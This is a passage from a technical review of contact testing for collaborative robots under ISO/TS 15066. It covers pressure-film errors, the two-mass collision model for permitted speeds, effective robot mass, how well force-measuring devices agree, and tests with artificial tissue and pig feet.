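where E describes the stiffness of the material. At the same force, a material eight times as stiff produces four times the peak pressure. The pad is too thin for the formula to be exact, but its thinness makes it behave even more stiffly.

A flat pad can also make the reading far too low. Düngler drove a block with a 1 cm² face into the device at 50 mm/s, and the pressure stayed below the film's minimum of 50 N/cm². When an artificial finger replaced the device, the pressure exceeded the film's maximum of 300 N/cm². The finger was round, so the block touched less of it and struck it partly with a sharp edge. The artificial finger may have been harder than a real one, but a difference of at least six times is too large to ignore. Düngler suggests using an artificial finger in tests where a robot could trap a real one.

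Soft pads may also explain an odd result for the abdomen, for which the older German guidance prescribed the softest pad. Düngler's robot could strike the abdomen at more than 400 mm/s without exceeding the force limit, but the block could not meet the pressure limit at any speed, though it did at 100 mm/s on the forearm. A real abdomen spreads a load well, so at least part of this result probably comes from how the film and pad deformed.

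### Edges and corners

Edges would be difficult to measure even with a film that never wrinkled. If a force F presses a rigid, flat-ended cylinder of radius a into a thick elastic material, the pressure at a distance r from the centre is

p(r) = F / (2πa√(a² − r²)).

The pressure is half the mean at the centre and rises without limit towards the rim. For a cylinder with a radius of 10 mm, the average pressure over the outermost millimetre is 2.3 times the mean, and over the outermost tenth of a millimetre it is 7.1 times the mean. A film with finer resolution therefore records a higher peak, and the readings do not converge as the resolution improves. Rounding the edge makes the peak finite, but the peak can still be narrower than a cell.

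The pad's bending adds to the effect. In Düngler's tests with the block, the pad curved away from the middle of the face, so the load moved to the edges. At higher speeds, the outline became darker and the middle became paler. Peak pressure therefore does not rise in proportion to force.

Corners are harder still because a flat film cannot cover them without being folded or cut. In the volunteer studies, this left gaps in the pressure data for the aluminium square. The Magdeburg team's software read the pressures along rings around the square and filled the gaps in each ring with a spline, a smooth curve through the measured points. The Mainz team used straight lines instead.

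The choice of interpolation method can change the peak pressure. Suppose the readings along a ring are 100 and 160 N/cm² just before a corner, and 160 and 100 N/cm² just after it, with one point missing in between. A straight line across the gap gives 160 N/cm² at the missing point. A cubic curve through the four readings keeps rising into the gap and gives 180 N/cm².

Filling a gap with a straight line between two measured points cannot produce a pressure above the higher of the two. If the Mainz team filled gaps only this way, the much higher pressures in its results must have come from the film's readings or another processing step.

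### Comparing a peak with a limit

In a robot test the film lies on the pad, while in a volunteer study it lies on the face of the probe, so the film bends differently even if both tests use the same type.

A fair comparison would need the same resolution, smoothing and scaling for the measured pressure and the limit. In the grid example, the same contact gave peaks between 100 and 300 N/cm² before scaling, so a tester could pass or fail a robot by changing the software settings. ISO's current limits make this comparison harder because they come from the disputed Mainz pressures.

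IFA avoids part of the problem in its conversion table by dividing the force by a fixed "equivalent" area of 0.85 cm². This removes outliers in the original pressure data, so the result is a smoothed peak.

With the table's average-pressure option, which uses 1.2 cm², a force of 100 N corresponds to 83 N/cm² instead of 118. Testers have to compare peak readings with peak limits and average readings with average limits. Comparing a peak reading with the average-pressure limit makes the test about 29% stricter, while comparing an average reading with the peak limit allows about 41% too much pressure. IFA warns that both areas may depend on the measuring system's filter and resolution, and that users without technical expertise should not change the default.

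ISO/TS 15066 has little guidance on these choices. According to IFA's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation*, it has no precise rules on the measuring arrangement or on measurement uncertainty, so two devices may give different results for the same load. ISO addressed this in ISO/PAS 5672, which has separate clauses on calibration and pressure sensors. The free preview lists these clauses but not their requirements, which are in the full text. ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover friction or shearing, although rubbing can also burst the capsules in a colour film.

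Two of the practical instructions in COVR's free protocol conflict. According to one, the film's sensitive area should cover 30 to 90% of the expected contact area, but according to the other, it must cover the contact area completely. The first instruction probably has the two areas swapped, since the instructions would agree if the contact had to fill 30 to 90% of the film.

Electronic film removes the timing problem, but it cannot stretch around a ball. A replacement would have to deform with a soft pad and still map the pressure in detail. One possible option is the camera-based touch sensor, which researchers already use on robot fingertips. A camera behind a soft gel records how the surface deforms, and software uses this to estimate the load. The camera could be too slow, since at 60 images a second it would capture only about two while the force of a typical impact rises to its peak.

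## How moving masses set the force and the permitted speed

The ISO/TS 15066 formula for calculating a permitted speed without a contact test is based on a simple collision model. The model also explains why a device bolted to a table measures a higher force than a hand in mid-air would experience.

### Two masses and a spring

The model behind the formula treats a collision as motion along a straight line. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. If the person is moving too, v is the relative speed. A hand moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s therefore lowers the robot's permitted speed by 0.5 m/s.

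The force peaks when both masses move at the same speed, v*. The model has no outside forces, so the total momentum stays the same:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*.

The robot starts with a kinetic energy of ½m_R v². At the peak, the two masses together have ½(m_R + m_H)v*², and the spring holds the rest. Inserting v* from the first equation gives

½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)v*² = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

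The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½μv² gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk).

Since 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H, the speed at which the force just reaches its limit is

v = (F/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) quotes this as equation A.6 of ISO/TS 15066. The specification's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not spring apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

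Their review contains two slips that matter to anyone who copies from it. The last form of their speed formula leaves the stored energy U = F²/(2k) outside the square root and omits a factor of two. The correct form is

v = √(2U × (1/m_R + 1/m_H)).

The printed form does not have the units of a speed. It would give 0.69 m/s instead of 1.36 m/s for the hand in the example below, but a result about 10% too high for an impact on the abdomen. F/√(km), with m as the lighter of the two masses, is a lower bound on the permitted speed, because the reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter mass. The review presents it as an upper bound. The permitted speed lies between 1 and 1.41 times this value.

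### A free hand and a trapped hand

The specification's table, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce, gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand in mid-air. The reduced mass is 0.6 × 10/10.6 = 0.566 kg, and the impact limit is 280 N, so

v = 280/√(0.566 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 m/s.

The model treats a hand trapped on a bench as infinitely heavy, so 1/m_H becomes zero and the reduced mass equals the robot's full 10 kg. The permitted speed drops to 0.32 m/s under a force limit of 280 N, and to 0.16 m/s under the slow-contact limit of 140 N. Svarny and colleagues calculate the same two speeds for a KUKA arm with about 20 kg of moving parts.

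| | Free hand, 280 N | Trapped hand, 280 N | Trapped hand, 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass (kg) | 0.57 | 10 | 10 |
| Permitted speed (m/s) | 1.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Robot's kinetic energy (J) | 9.2 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Energy stored in the hand at the peak (J) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Time from contact to peak (ms) | 4 | 18 | 18 |

The free hand stores only about 6% of the robot's energy because it moves out of the way. The hand is travelling at 1.28 m/s when the force peaks. If it then hits a machine frame, the same formula gives a second impact of about 270 N. If the tissue springs back perfectly, the hand leaves the robot at twice that speed, and the second impact could reach 540 N. The 1.36 m/s figure is therefore reasonable only where the hand has room to slow down.

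According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 only applies a lower force limit to slow contact and does not explicitly treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy. An integrator who lowers the limit to 140 N but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg would calculate a permitted speed of 0.68 m/s. At that speed, the force on a trapped hand would be almost 590 N. Zanella and colleagues recommend using an infinite mass whenever the body part cannot move, which is the safer reading.

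The force limit for a trapped hand depends partly on what the robot does after the impact. In tests by Svarny and colleagues, a UR10e pulled back from the measuring device so quickly that the force curve showed only a short spike, while a KUKA LBR iiwa stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues suggest that the 280 N limit could apply to the UR10e, while the KUKA would have to stay below 140 N. Two robots with the same effective mass could then have permitted speeds that differ by a factor of two.

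A larger contact area raises the permitted speed only while pressure is the stricter limit. For slow contact with the hand, force is the stricter limit by the time the area reaches 0.74 cm², and increasing the area further permits no extra speed. Zanella and colleagues' statement that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed therefore does not hold for such contact.

### How heavy a robot arm is at the point of contact

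A robot arm does not hit with its whole weight, because its joints let parts of it lag behind. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as

m_R = M/2 + m_L,

where M is the mass of all the moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the gripper. An arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg gripper therefore counts as 10 kg in every posture and every direction. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint (2023)* criticises the rule for this reason and describes large overestimates of the mass.

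The more exact method calculates the effective mass from the arm's posture:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M_q⁻¹ Jᵀ u).

Here u is the direction of impact, and the matrix M_q describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration at each joint. The Jacobian matrix, J, converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both matrices change as the arm bends, so the effective mass changes too.

The two methods can give quite different results, as with an 18 kg rod swinging on a hinge at one end. The simple rule gives the rod an effective mass of 9 kg. Its true effective mass is its moment of inertia divided by the square of the distance between the hinge and the contact point, which is 6 kg at the tip and 24 kg at the middle. The simple rule is therefore cautious for the outer fifth of the rod and unsafe everywhere else. For 9 kg, the formula permits a speed of 0.34 m/s against a trapped hand. At that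 speed, the middle of the rod would hit the hand with a force of about 460 N instead of 280 N.

The middle of a rod moves half as fast as its tip, which reduces the danger in practice, but an integrator who calculates a separate speed limit for the robot's elbow could still run into this problem. The effective mass also becomes very large when a nearly straight arm pushes along its own length, because the joints can hardly give way in that direction. In a paper on conflicting readings of ISO/TS 15066, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) note that the specification tells integrators to avoid contact in such postures.

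For the Franka Emika arm used in the study, the simple rule gives an effective mass of 5.54 kg and the posture-based method gives 2.9 kg. The lower value permits a 38% higher speed against a trapped hand, but only about 4% higher against a free hand, because the hand's 0.6 kg mostly determines the reduced mass. Calculating the robot's effective mass exactly is therefore worth the effort mainly for trapped body parts, or for heavy ones such as the trunk.

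The posture-based method also agrees well with direct measurement. In pendulum tests on a Franka and a KUKA arm, its values differed from the measured effective mass by 1.1 to 7.8%. But it requires data that manufacturers often do not publish. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable link masses from the manufacturer for only one of their four robots, and had a full dynamic model for only one, the Franka.

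### Testing the formula on four robots

Kirschner and colleagues drove the four robots into a fixed measuring device that represented a trapped hand. They set the speeds with the formula and the simple mass rule, so the peak force should have been about 280 N. Each robot struck the device at a central position in its workspace and at one further out.

| Robot | Effective mass by the simple rule (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Central position (N) | Outer position (N) |
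|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 5.5 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.9 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.8 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 11.4 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four robots exceeded 280 N at the central position. The printed speeds are 8 to 10% lower than the formula gives for these masses, so the excess would have been larger at the full calculated speeds. The Techman result is the most surprising because Kirschner and colleagues had to use the robot's total mass, including parts that do not move, which should have made the calculated speed lower than necessary.

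Repeating the test on the Franka with the posture-based mass made the prediction worse, although this mass should be more accurate. At 0.55 m/s, the Franka produced 413 N at the central position and 347 N at the outer one. The simple rule probably predicts better because its overestimate of the arm's mass partly cancels an error in the collision model, which ignores the motors that keep pushing during the impact.

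Suppose the motors add a constant push P. By the time the spring has compressed by x, they have added an energy of Px. For a fixed device, the energy balance is then

½m_R v² + Px = ½kx²,

and since F = kx, the peak force is

F = P + √(P² + v²m_R k).

With the Franka's posture-based mass of 2.9 kg, a constant push of about 127 N would explain the 413 N reading, and one of 84 N would explain the 289 N reading at the lower speed. These values are rough because a real controller does not push with a constant force, but they show that a moderate push is enough to explain the discrepancy.

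The simple mass rule is therefore unsafe when the arm's true effective mass exceeds half its moving mass, or when the motors add more force than the rule's overestimate covers. Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the formula to estimate impact forces on a trapped hand, and recommend measured force maps instead. Svarny and colleagues also found errors in both directions, depending on where in the workspace the robot struck.

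Kirschner and colleagues report the opposite error for the back, where they say the formula usually overestimates the force by more than 100 N. This result is hard to use because the paper lists a test speed of only 0.40 m/s, whereas the formula permits the Franka about 0.95 m/s against a back that cannot move. At 0.40 m/s, the formula predicts about 176 N, close to the measured 191 and 147 N.

### Measuring a free collision

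A measuring device bolted to a rigid frame behaves like a trapped body part. If the 10 kg robot from the example hit such a device at 1.36 m/s, the reading would be almost 1,180 N, over four times the force on a free hand. Most commercial devices cannot measure that much force. Kirschner and colleagues skipped tests at the free-hand speeds because they expected the forces to exceed their device's 500 N range.

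One solution is to mount the device on low-friction rails and add weights until its moving mass equals that of the body part. The device recoils when the robot hits it. Researchers at NIST built such a device, and RIA TR R15.806-2018, a US technical report on contact testing, specifies a movable device for free collisions.

Rails work best for horizontal impacts, because on a vertical rail the device's weight would pull it down. A more recent test rig compensates for this weight so it can also measure vertical impacts. Such devices are also hard to make light enough, because the carriage has to carry the whole instrument, including the housing and the load cell. A carriage that weighs several kilograms is too heavy to represent a 0.6 kg hand.

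Other laboratories use pendulums. *A Pendulum Apparatus to Evaluate Unconstrained Human-Robot Contact* (Staab, Byner and colleagues, 2020) describes one built at the robot manufacturer ABB. Its mass is adjustable, and the height of its swing shows how much energy the robot transferred. *A Pendulum Approach to Understanding the Dynamics of Transient Contact* (Samarathunga, Fassi and colleagues, 2024) combines a pendulum with a model of the robot's mass that accounts for posture and direction.

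A pendulum has an effective mass of its own, which is usually smaller than its weight. If J_S is its moment of inertia about its centre of gravity, m its mass, l the distance from the pivot to the centre of gravity, and l_c the distance from the pivot to the point of impact, then

m_eff = (J_S + ml²)/l_c².

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* used pig feet attached to a 4.54 kg pendulum. The pendulum's effective mass was only 2.58 kg, about the same as a hand and lower arm together in the ISO table. A second pendulum with a hard, edged tip represented the robot.

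The 720 impacts give a rough check on how much the recoiling mass matters. The two-mass formula predicts 22 to 36% more force with an effective mass of 6.4 kg than with 2.6 kg, depending on the mass of the robot pendulum. In the experiment, the share of impacts that cut the skin rose from 20 to 32% with the larger mass for a wedge-shaped tip, but stayed at about 40% for a thin metal edge. The researchers concluded that a difference of a few kilograms probably does not change the injuries much, but they had not designed the study for statistical tests. A sensor error also left them without force readings for the lighter pendulum, so they could not test the formula directly.

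The contrast with trapped pig feet was clearer, since the robot masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high when the foot could recoil. Even with recoil, the three tips cut the skin in 20 to 63% of impacts at speeds of up to 2 m/s. A speed of 1.36 m/s may satisfy the force limit for a free hand, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that carries sharp parts.

*An Investigation of the Measurement of Transient Contacts in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2022) compared a fixed measuring device with one on a sledge and one on a pendulum. It noted that the test arrangement for short impacts had no consistent definition. Two testers could therefore report quite different forces for the same robot.

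### Converting a fixed reading into a free one

Most companies own a fixed device, so a calculation that replaces the rails would be useful. It follows directly from the two-mass model. For the same speed and stiffness, the fixed force is v√(m_R k) and the free force is v√(μk). Dividing one by the other gives

F_free = F_fixed × √(m_H/(m_H + m_R)).

If the body part has an effective mass of 6 kg and the robot has one of 9 kg, the factor is √(6/15) = 0.63. A reading of 200 N from a fixed device then corresponds to a force of 126 N on a body part that is free to move. The stiffness cancels out, so in theory the conversion works with any spring.

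The tester can calculate the robot's effective mass from the measurement. The fixed device absorbs all the robot's momentum as it stops the robot, and this momentum equals the area under the force curve up to the peak. Dividing that area by the impact speed gives the mass. This has an advantage over using a mass from a data sheet, because any push from the motors adds to the area and raises the calculated mass.

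The engineers who proposed this conversion compared its results with forces measured on a rail-mounted device. They used three robots (a UR3e, a UR10e and a Doosan M0607) moving at 50 to 650 mm/s, and two measuring devices set up to represent the abdomen, the breastbone and the back of the hand. Across more than 1,000 results, the converted force averaged 13.4% (12.2 N) higher than the force on the rail-mounted device. The conversion overestimated the force in 91% of cases, which is the safer direction for an error.

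The probable cause is that the exact moment of first contact is hard to detect. If the software starts measuring slightly late, it misses part of the area under the curve and underestimates the robot's mass. The converted force is then too high. For the remaining cases, the engineers suggest multiplying the result by a safety factor of 1.1, which reduces the share of underestimates to less than 1% and lowers the permitted speed by about 9%.

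They also tested a shortcut that treats the force curve as a triangle, for users who cannot calculate the area under it. With this shortcut, the mean overestimate rose only slightly, to 15.9%. The main gap in the validation is at low body masses. The moving device weighed between 4 and 22 kg, so the tests do not show whether the conversion works for a body part of 0.6 kg.

The method has already reached practical guidance. According to *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications (2026)*, ISO/PAS 5672 uses the same scaling factor for rigidly fixed devices. COVR includes it in the test protocol for movable objects and applies it to pressure as well as force. Its version approximates the force curve as a quarter of a sine wave:

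m_R = 2TF/(πv),

where T is the time from first contact to the peak. This is exact for a mass that hits a linear spring.

COVR's worked example shows how sensitive the result is to T. The robot hits the device at 0.5 m/s, and the force reaches 313 N after 0.23 s. The formula then gives a robot mass of 92 kg, which is implausible for a lightweight arm. With the spring and pad that the protocol specifies for the forearm, the force would reach 313 N in about 0.03 s at this speed, so the example's time probably has a misplaced decimal point. If the time were 0.023 s, the robot's mass would be 9.2 kg, and the converted force would be 288 N instead of 185 N. A tester who makes the same mistake could pass a dangerous robot, but an implausibly large robot mass suggests that the time is wrong.

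### Which mass recoils?

COVR gives the hand an effective mass of 5 kg, more than eight times the value in ISO/TS 15066. It uses 50 kg for the upper and lower arm, while ISO uses 3 and 2 kg. For the 10 kg robot, a fixed reading of 400 N converts to 231 N with COVR's hand mass and to 95 N with ISO's. The speed formula permits 0.56 m/s with COVR's hand mass, compared with 1.36 m/s with ISO's.

The disagreement is about how much of the body recoils with the part the robot hits. ISO's values already include some of the mass of neighbouring parts. Zanella and colleagues explain that an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO counts it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO counts it as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away.

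A small mass is plausible for a relaxed hand. In the example, the force peaks after 4 ms, when the hand has moved only about 2 mm, so a loose wrist has hardly begun to pull the forearm along. A worwho grips a heavy tool with a stiff wrist presents a much larger mass, which includes the tool. Real tissue is also softer at first than the model's spring, so there is more time for the rest of the arm to be pulled along. No measurement in living people has shown which value is right, and *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* calls for such studies. Until they exist, COVR's 5 kg is the more cautious choice for a hand, although it makes the robot slower.

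### What else the model leaves out

The model's linear spring doesn't capture the low initial stiffness in the Magdeburg response curves, and its stiffness constants are often wrong. For the forearm muscle at 170 N, ISO's constant gives a stored energy of 0.36 J, less than half the measured value, so the formula sets the robot's speed limit about a third lower than necessary. For the shin, ISO's constant is too low, so the permitted speed is roughly one and a half times what it should be.

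*Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* describes two alternatives to the linear spring. In the Hertz model, force is proportional to compression raised to a power, typically 1.5 for a rounded contact. The Hunt–Crossley model adds a damping term for the energy the material absorbs. With a power of 1.5 and no damping, peak force is proportional to speed to the power of 1.2, so doubling the speed multiplies the peak force by about 2.3, compared with 2 for a linear spring. In robot tests, force usually rises in proportion to speed, but this is weak evidence that the same is true for people, because the measuring devices contain linear springs.

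The model also allows motion in only one direction. A human arm can rotate at the shoulder and elbow, and a glancing blow drags across the skin as well as pressing on it. A rail-mounted device has the same limitation. The simplification is most reasonable in the first few milliseconds, before the limb has time to turn.

The robot's controller can also change the collision force. Svarny and colleagues suspect that it reacts quickly enough to affect even the first force peak. When they lowered the KUKA's torque limit from 30 to 10 Nm, the forces fell by about 5% on average.

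Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm behave as if it had a lower effective mass, which would permit higher speeds under the formula. In simulations, this allowed a Franka arm to move faster. But the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 ms, and a controller running at 1,000 updates a second updates only about four times before then. An integrator would therefore need to confirm the lower mass in real impacts before raising the speed. Choosing a posture with a low effective mass is a safer way to gain speed, because it reduces the force even if the controller does not react.

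## How well devices match each other and living tissue

Researchers have good evidence that devices repeat their own readings, some evidence that different devices agree, and very little evidence that any of them responds like living tissue. A device can repeat its readings almost perfectly and still disagree with another maker's device, and two devices that agree can both respond quite differently from a person.

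### Three devices under the same blows

Zimmermann and colleagues compared three commercial devices from different makers on two test benches. On one bench, a linear motor pushed a metal tappet into the device over a set distance at various speeds. On the other, a pendulum with a hard, nearly flat face struck the device with about 0.5 or 1 J of energy. The team used springs of 40 and 75 N/mm and three kinds of pad.

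Each device gave consistent readings. In 30 identical strokes of the motor, the peak force measured by one device had a standard deviation of less than 1%. In the pendulum tests, with five blows per setting, the average standard deviations for the three devices were 1.4%, 0.4% and 0.6%. If repeated collisions give clearly different forces, the robot or the mounting is therefore a more likely cause than the device.

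The devices agreed with each other less closely. Their peak force readings for the same blow differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%, and the differences grew with softer pads. If one device reads 130 N for a trapped hand, another could read 143 N, which is over the 140 N limit. Because force rises roughly in proportion to speed, a company with the higher-reading device would have to run its robot about 9% more slowly.

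These figures come from contact with a nearly flat surface. The pads absorbed more energy when the contact area was small or the material was soft, so readings from devices with different pads may differ by more than 10% when a small tool strikes them.

The motor tests showed a larger error. At higher speeds, one device began to oscillate, and its peak readings rose 10 to 25% above the force produced by the same compression at low speed. Its moving parts weigh about 1.5 kg. The other two devices have much lighter ones and overshot noticeably less. Zimmermann and colleagues do not consider the overshoot dangerous, because it makes the reading too high, but a reading 25% too high would require an integrator to slow the robot by a fifth. Different control settings reduced the effect in their trials with a real robot.

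All three devices have the same layout and nominal springs, so they would agree with each other just as well if those springs were wrong for the body part. Zimmermann and colleagues write that too few data exist to verify whether such devices represent the body adequately.

### How the moving plate distorts a short impact

The load cell sits behind the spring, so it measures the push of the spring and not the force at the surface. Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Dynamics of Biofidelic Sensors*, describe the difference with the equation

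f = mẍ + cẋ + kx.

Here f is the force at the surface, x is the distance the plate has moved, m is the mass of the plate and its guides, c describes friction and k is the stiffness of the spring. The device reports only kx. In a slow squeeze the other two terms are tiny, so the reading is correct. In a fast impact, part of the force goes into accelerating the plate, and the plate can oscillate on its spring after the force has changed.

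The team found these values for one commercial device by tapping its plate with a plastic hammer and recording the oscillation. The plate swung 32 times a second. Its damping ratio was 0.07, which means each swing was about 64% as large as the one before. At a ratio of 0 the plate would swing forever, and at 1 it would return to rest without swinging.

The spring had a nominal stiffness of 75 N/mm, but a compression test gave about 69 N/mm. From this stiffness and the frequency, the team calculated a moving mass of 1.67 kg. A spring that is 8% too soft lowers the reading by about 4% for the same impact energy, or by about 3% with a hard pad in front of it, which makes a robot look slightly safer than it is.

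Samarathunga and colleagues then simulated pulses of different lengths. The device measured a half-second push correctly but could not reliably measure pulses of about 0.01 s or less. Fully damping the device would stop it from oscillating, but it would respond more slowly and underestimate short peaks even more. Its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow without losing more than about 30% of their strength, would drop from 50 to 21 Hz. A lighter plate is a better remedy, because reducing its mass to a quarter would double the bandwidth.

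The 0.01 s (10 ms) boundary matters most for free collisions. In the two-mass model from the previous section, a 10 kg robot stays in contact with a trapped hand for about 36 ms but with a free hand for 9 ms. A different spring would not help, because a softer one slows the plate as much as it lengthens the contact. Mounting the device on rails would not make it recoil like a free hand, because the moving plate alone weighs almost three times as much as the 0.6 kg ISO assigns to a hand.

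The exact boundary is uncertain. The simulation treats the surface force as given, but in a real collision the plate's inertia also changes it. The team checked its model with a pendulum much lighter than a robot arm. The paper reports an effective mass of 1.67 to 2.68 kg for the pendulum, but its own formula and dimensions give only 0.3 to 1.2 kg. Tests with heavier impactors and other devices would show how far the result applies.

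Mounting direction also changed the recorded curve. When the pendulum struck the device from above, its weight kept pressing afterwards, so the reading settled at a positive value rather than returning to zero as it did after a strike from the side. The guides produced more friction in the sideways position.

Some curves dipped below zero because the plate was still swinging after contact. A pendulum can only push on the plate, so a negative reading indicates that oscillation has distorted the curve, perhaps including its peak.

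Buyers cannot easily avoid a slow device, because the specifications may not state its bandwidth. Samarathunga and colleagues compared the specifications of three models from two makers, and none gave a bandwidth. Zimmermann and colleagues want makers to publish the moving mass and to calibrate each device with a defined impact. Until makers do so, a tester could repeat the hammer test, which needs only the device's own force curve.

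### Differences between laboratories

Even identical devices can give different results if laboratories set up the test differently. *Analysis of interlaboratory safety related tests* (Scibilia, Valori and colleagues, 2021) compared the same collision tests at four European laboratories. According to Samarathunga and colleagues' summary, force usually rose in proportion to speed, as the ISO formula predicts, but the result also depended on the robot's controller, how the laboratory fixed the device and the distance from the robot's base. Zimmermann and colleagues advise testers to check how rigidly they have mounted the device.

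*Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur, 2021) proposed three rounds of comparison tests between laboratories, because ISO/TS 15066 had no uniform measuring procedure. These rounds would reveal errors that a laboratory cannot find by repeating its own test. For example, if a loose mount lowers every reading by the same amount, the results will still look consistent.

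In the most recent overview, *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) reviewed 68 studies published since 2011. They conclude that standards should specify the moving mass, frequency response and calibration of measuring devices, and how laboratories mount them. The studies by Zimmermann and Samarathunga support this conclusion well.

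The review overstates its evidence when it describes "extreme variances" between certified devices. It cites Zimmermann and colleagues, who found differences of 5 to 10%. The 10 to 25% overshoot fits that description somewhat better, but it occurred mainly in one device during fast, motor-driven strokes.

The review's confidence grades also need careful interpretation. Each study could earn up to three points for the standing of its journal or conference, three for its methods and three for how recent it was. A total of eight or nine meant "high confidence", so a new article in a highly ranked journal could receive that grade with only two of the three points for methods. Of the 68 studies, 21 received it, including one on a prototype whose developers had tested its stiffness only by pressing it slowly in a machine.

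### Artificial tissue

NIST, the US standards institute, built a test rig that damages artificial tissue rather than only compressing a spring. *Human-Robot Collaboration Dynamic Impact Testing and Calibration Instrument* (Dagalakis, Yoo and Oeste, 2016) describes the rig's adjustable impact force and the adjustable foundation beneath the tissue. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a drop test in which tools fall onto synthetic skin over ballistic gelatine, with a spring under the base plate to imitate the body's flexibility. The skin is chrome-tanned cowhide.

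The artificial tissue can show where and how an impact deforms the body. The NIST team made samples of artificial abdominal tissue with embedded markers that showed how severely a blow had deformed the inside. The team struck the samples with forces and average pressures below, at and above the limits in a proposed ISO standard. In *Biosimulant Artifact with Embedded Calcium Alginate Bead Sensor*, Shi and Dagalakis embedded small beads that give a clear sign of severe injury. Slides from NIST (2019) describe further impact tests with artificial fat of different thicknesses. Fat thickness varies between people, and a standard spring cannot reproduce that variation.

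Each test needs a new one of these samples, so variations in manufacture could affect the result. Researchers also need to know what load would cause the same injury in a person before they can treat a broken bead as a sign of that injury. Otherwise, they can use the samples to rank two tools by the damage they do, but not to set a limit for either tool.

Researchers have compared a few kinds of artificial tissue with human data. In *Numerical assessment of low-speed impacts on ballistic gelatin*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) checked a computer model against impacts on gelatine mounted on a spring stage. They then used the model to calculate forces and deformations for the human chest, and compared these with tests on people. This check is useful, but it covers only the chest and depends on the model to relate the gelatine results to it.

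*Mechanical Characterization of Synthetic Gels for Creation of Surrogate Hands* tested six grades of gel as substitutes for hand tissue, with and without a tube to imitate bone. The softer grades behaved similarly to real hand specimens in impacts of 8 to 10 J. In the two-mass model, however, a trapped hand reaches ISO's 280 N impact limit at about 0.5 J. A gel that matches a hand at 16 to 20 times this energy may be too stiff or too soft in a permitted contact, because tissue stiffens as it compresses.

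### Pig feet and sharp tools

Animal tissue can show cuts that a spring and a pad cannot. For *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, a Munich team used the back of pig feet to represent the back of the hand, and dew claws, the small toes behind the foot, to represent fingers. The team thawed the samples for 12 hours, kept the skin moist and tied each sample to the recoiling pendulum described in the previous section. After each impact, they looked and felt for damage. If they found a clear cut or a change under the skin, they also examined the tendon and bone.

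Of the 714 valid impacts, 94 left no visible injury, 268 left an imprint and 333 cut the skin. In the other 19, the tip pierced the skin and marked the bone. All 19 occurred near the end of the dew claws, where the skin is thin and stretched over the bone.

The table gives the mean peak force and standard deviation, in newtons, for the heavier of the two recoiling masses.

| Tip | No visible injury | Imprint | Cut |
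|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 114 ± 75 | 325 ± 179 | 514 ± 89 |
| Pointed corner | 57 ± 27 | 105 ± 97 | 448 ± 246 |
| Sheet, 1.5 mm thick | 122 ± 89 | 280 ± 158 | 568 ± 100 |

For the pointed corner, one standard deviation below the mean cutting force is about 200 N, well under ISO's impact limit of 280 N for the hand. A sharp corner could therefore cut the skin in a collision that stays within the force limit. Speed indicated the risk of cuts more clearly than force did. Below 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts, but the corner cut the skin in one in six impacts with the heavier mass.

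The force values are rough because the sensor had an official range of 500 N and took only 300 readings a second. It would have recorded about three values in a 10 ms contact and could easily have missed the peak. The true forces may therefore be higher than the table shows, which would weaken the comparison with the 280 N limit.

Pig skin also differs from human skin in thickness, which the Munich team gives as 1 to 6 mm, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Dead tissue cannot bruise either, so an imprint might correspond to a harmless dent or to an injury that would hurt for days. The team asks for comparative studies on people before anyone treats pig feet as an accurate substitute for hands. For now, its results support testing sharp tools separately more strongly than they support a particular safe speed.

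### A spring with adjustable stiffness

The University of Ferrara's impact tester replaces exchangeable springs with an adjustable mechanism. *A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications* describes two M-shaped steel springs that turn when the user moves a slider. When the springs lie across the direction of impact they hardly resist, and when they lie along it they resist fully. For small movements, the stiffness is

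K = 2K_s sin²θ,

where K_s is the stiffness of one spring and θ is its angle from the position of least resistance. The paper prints sin(2θ) instead, which would wrongly give a stiffness of zero at 90°, where the paper itself expects the maximum.

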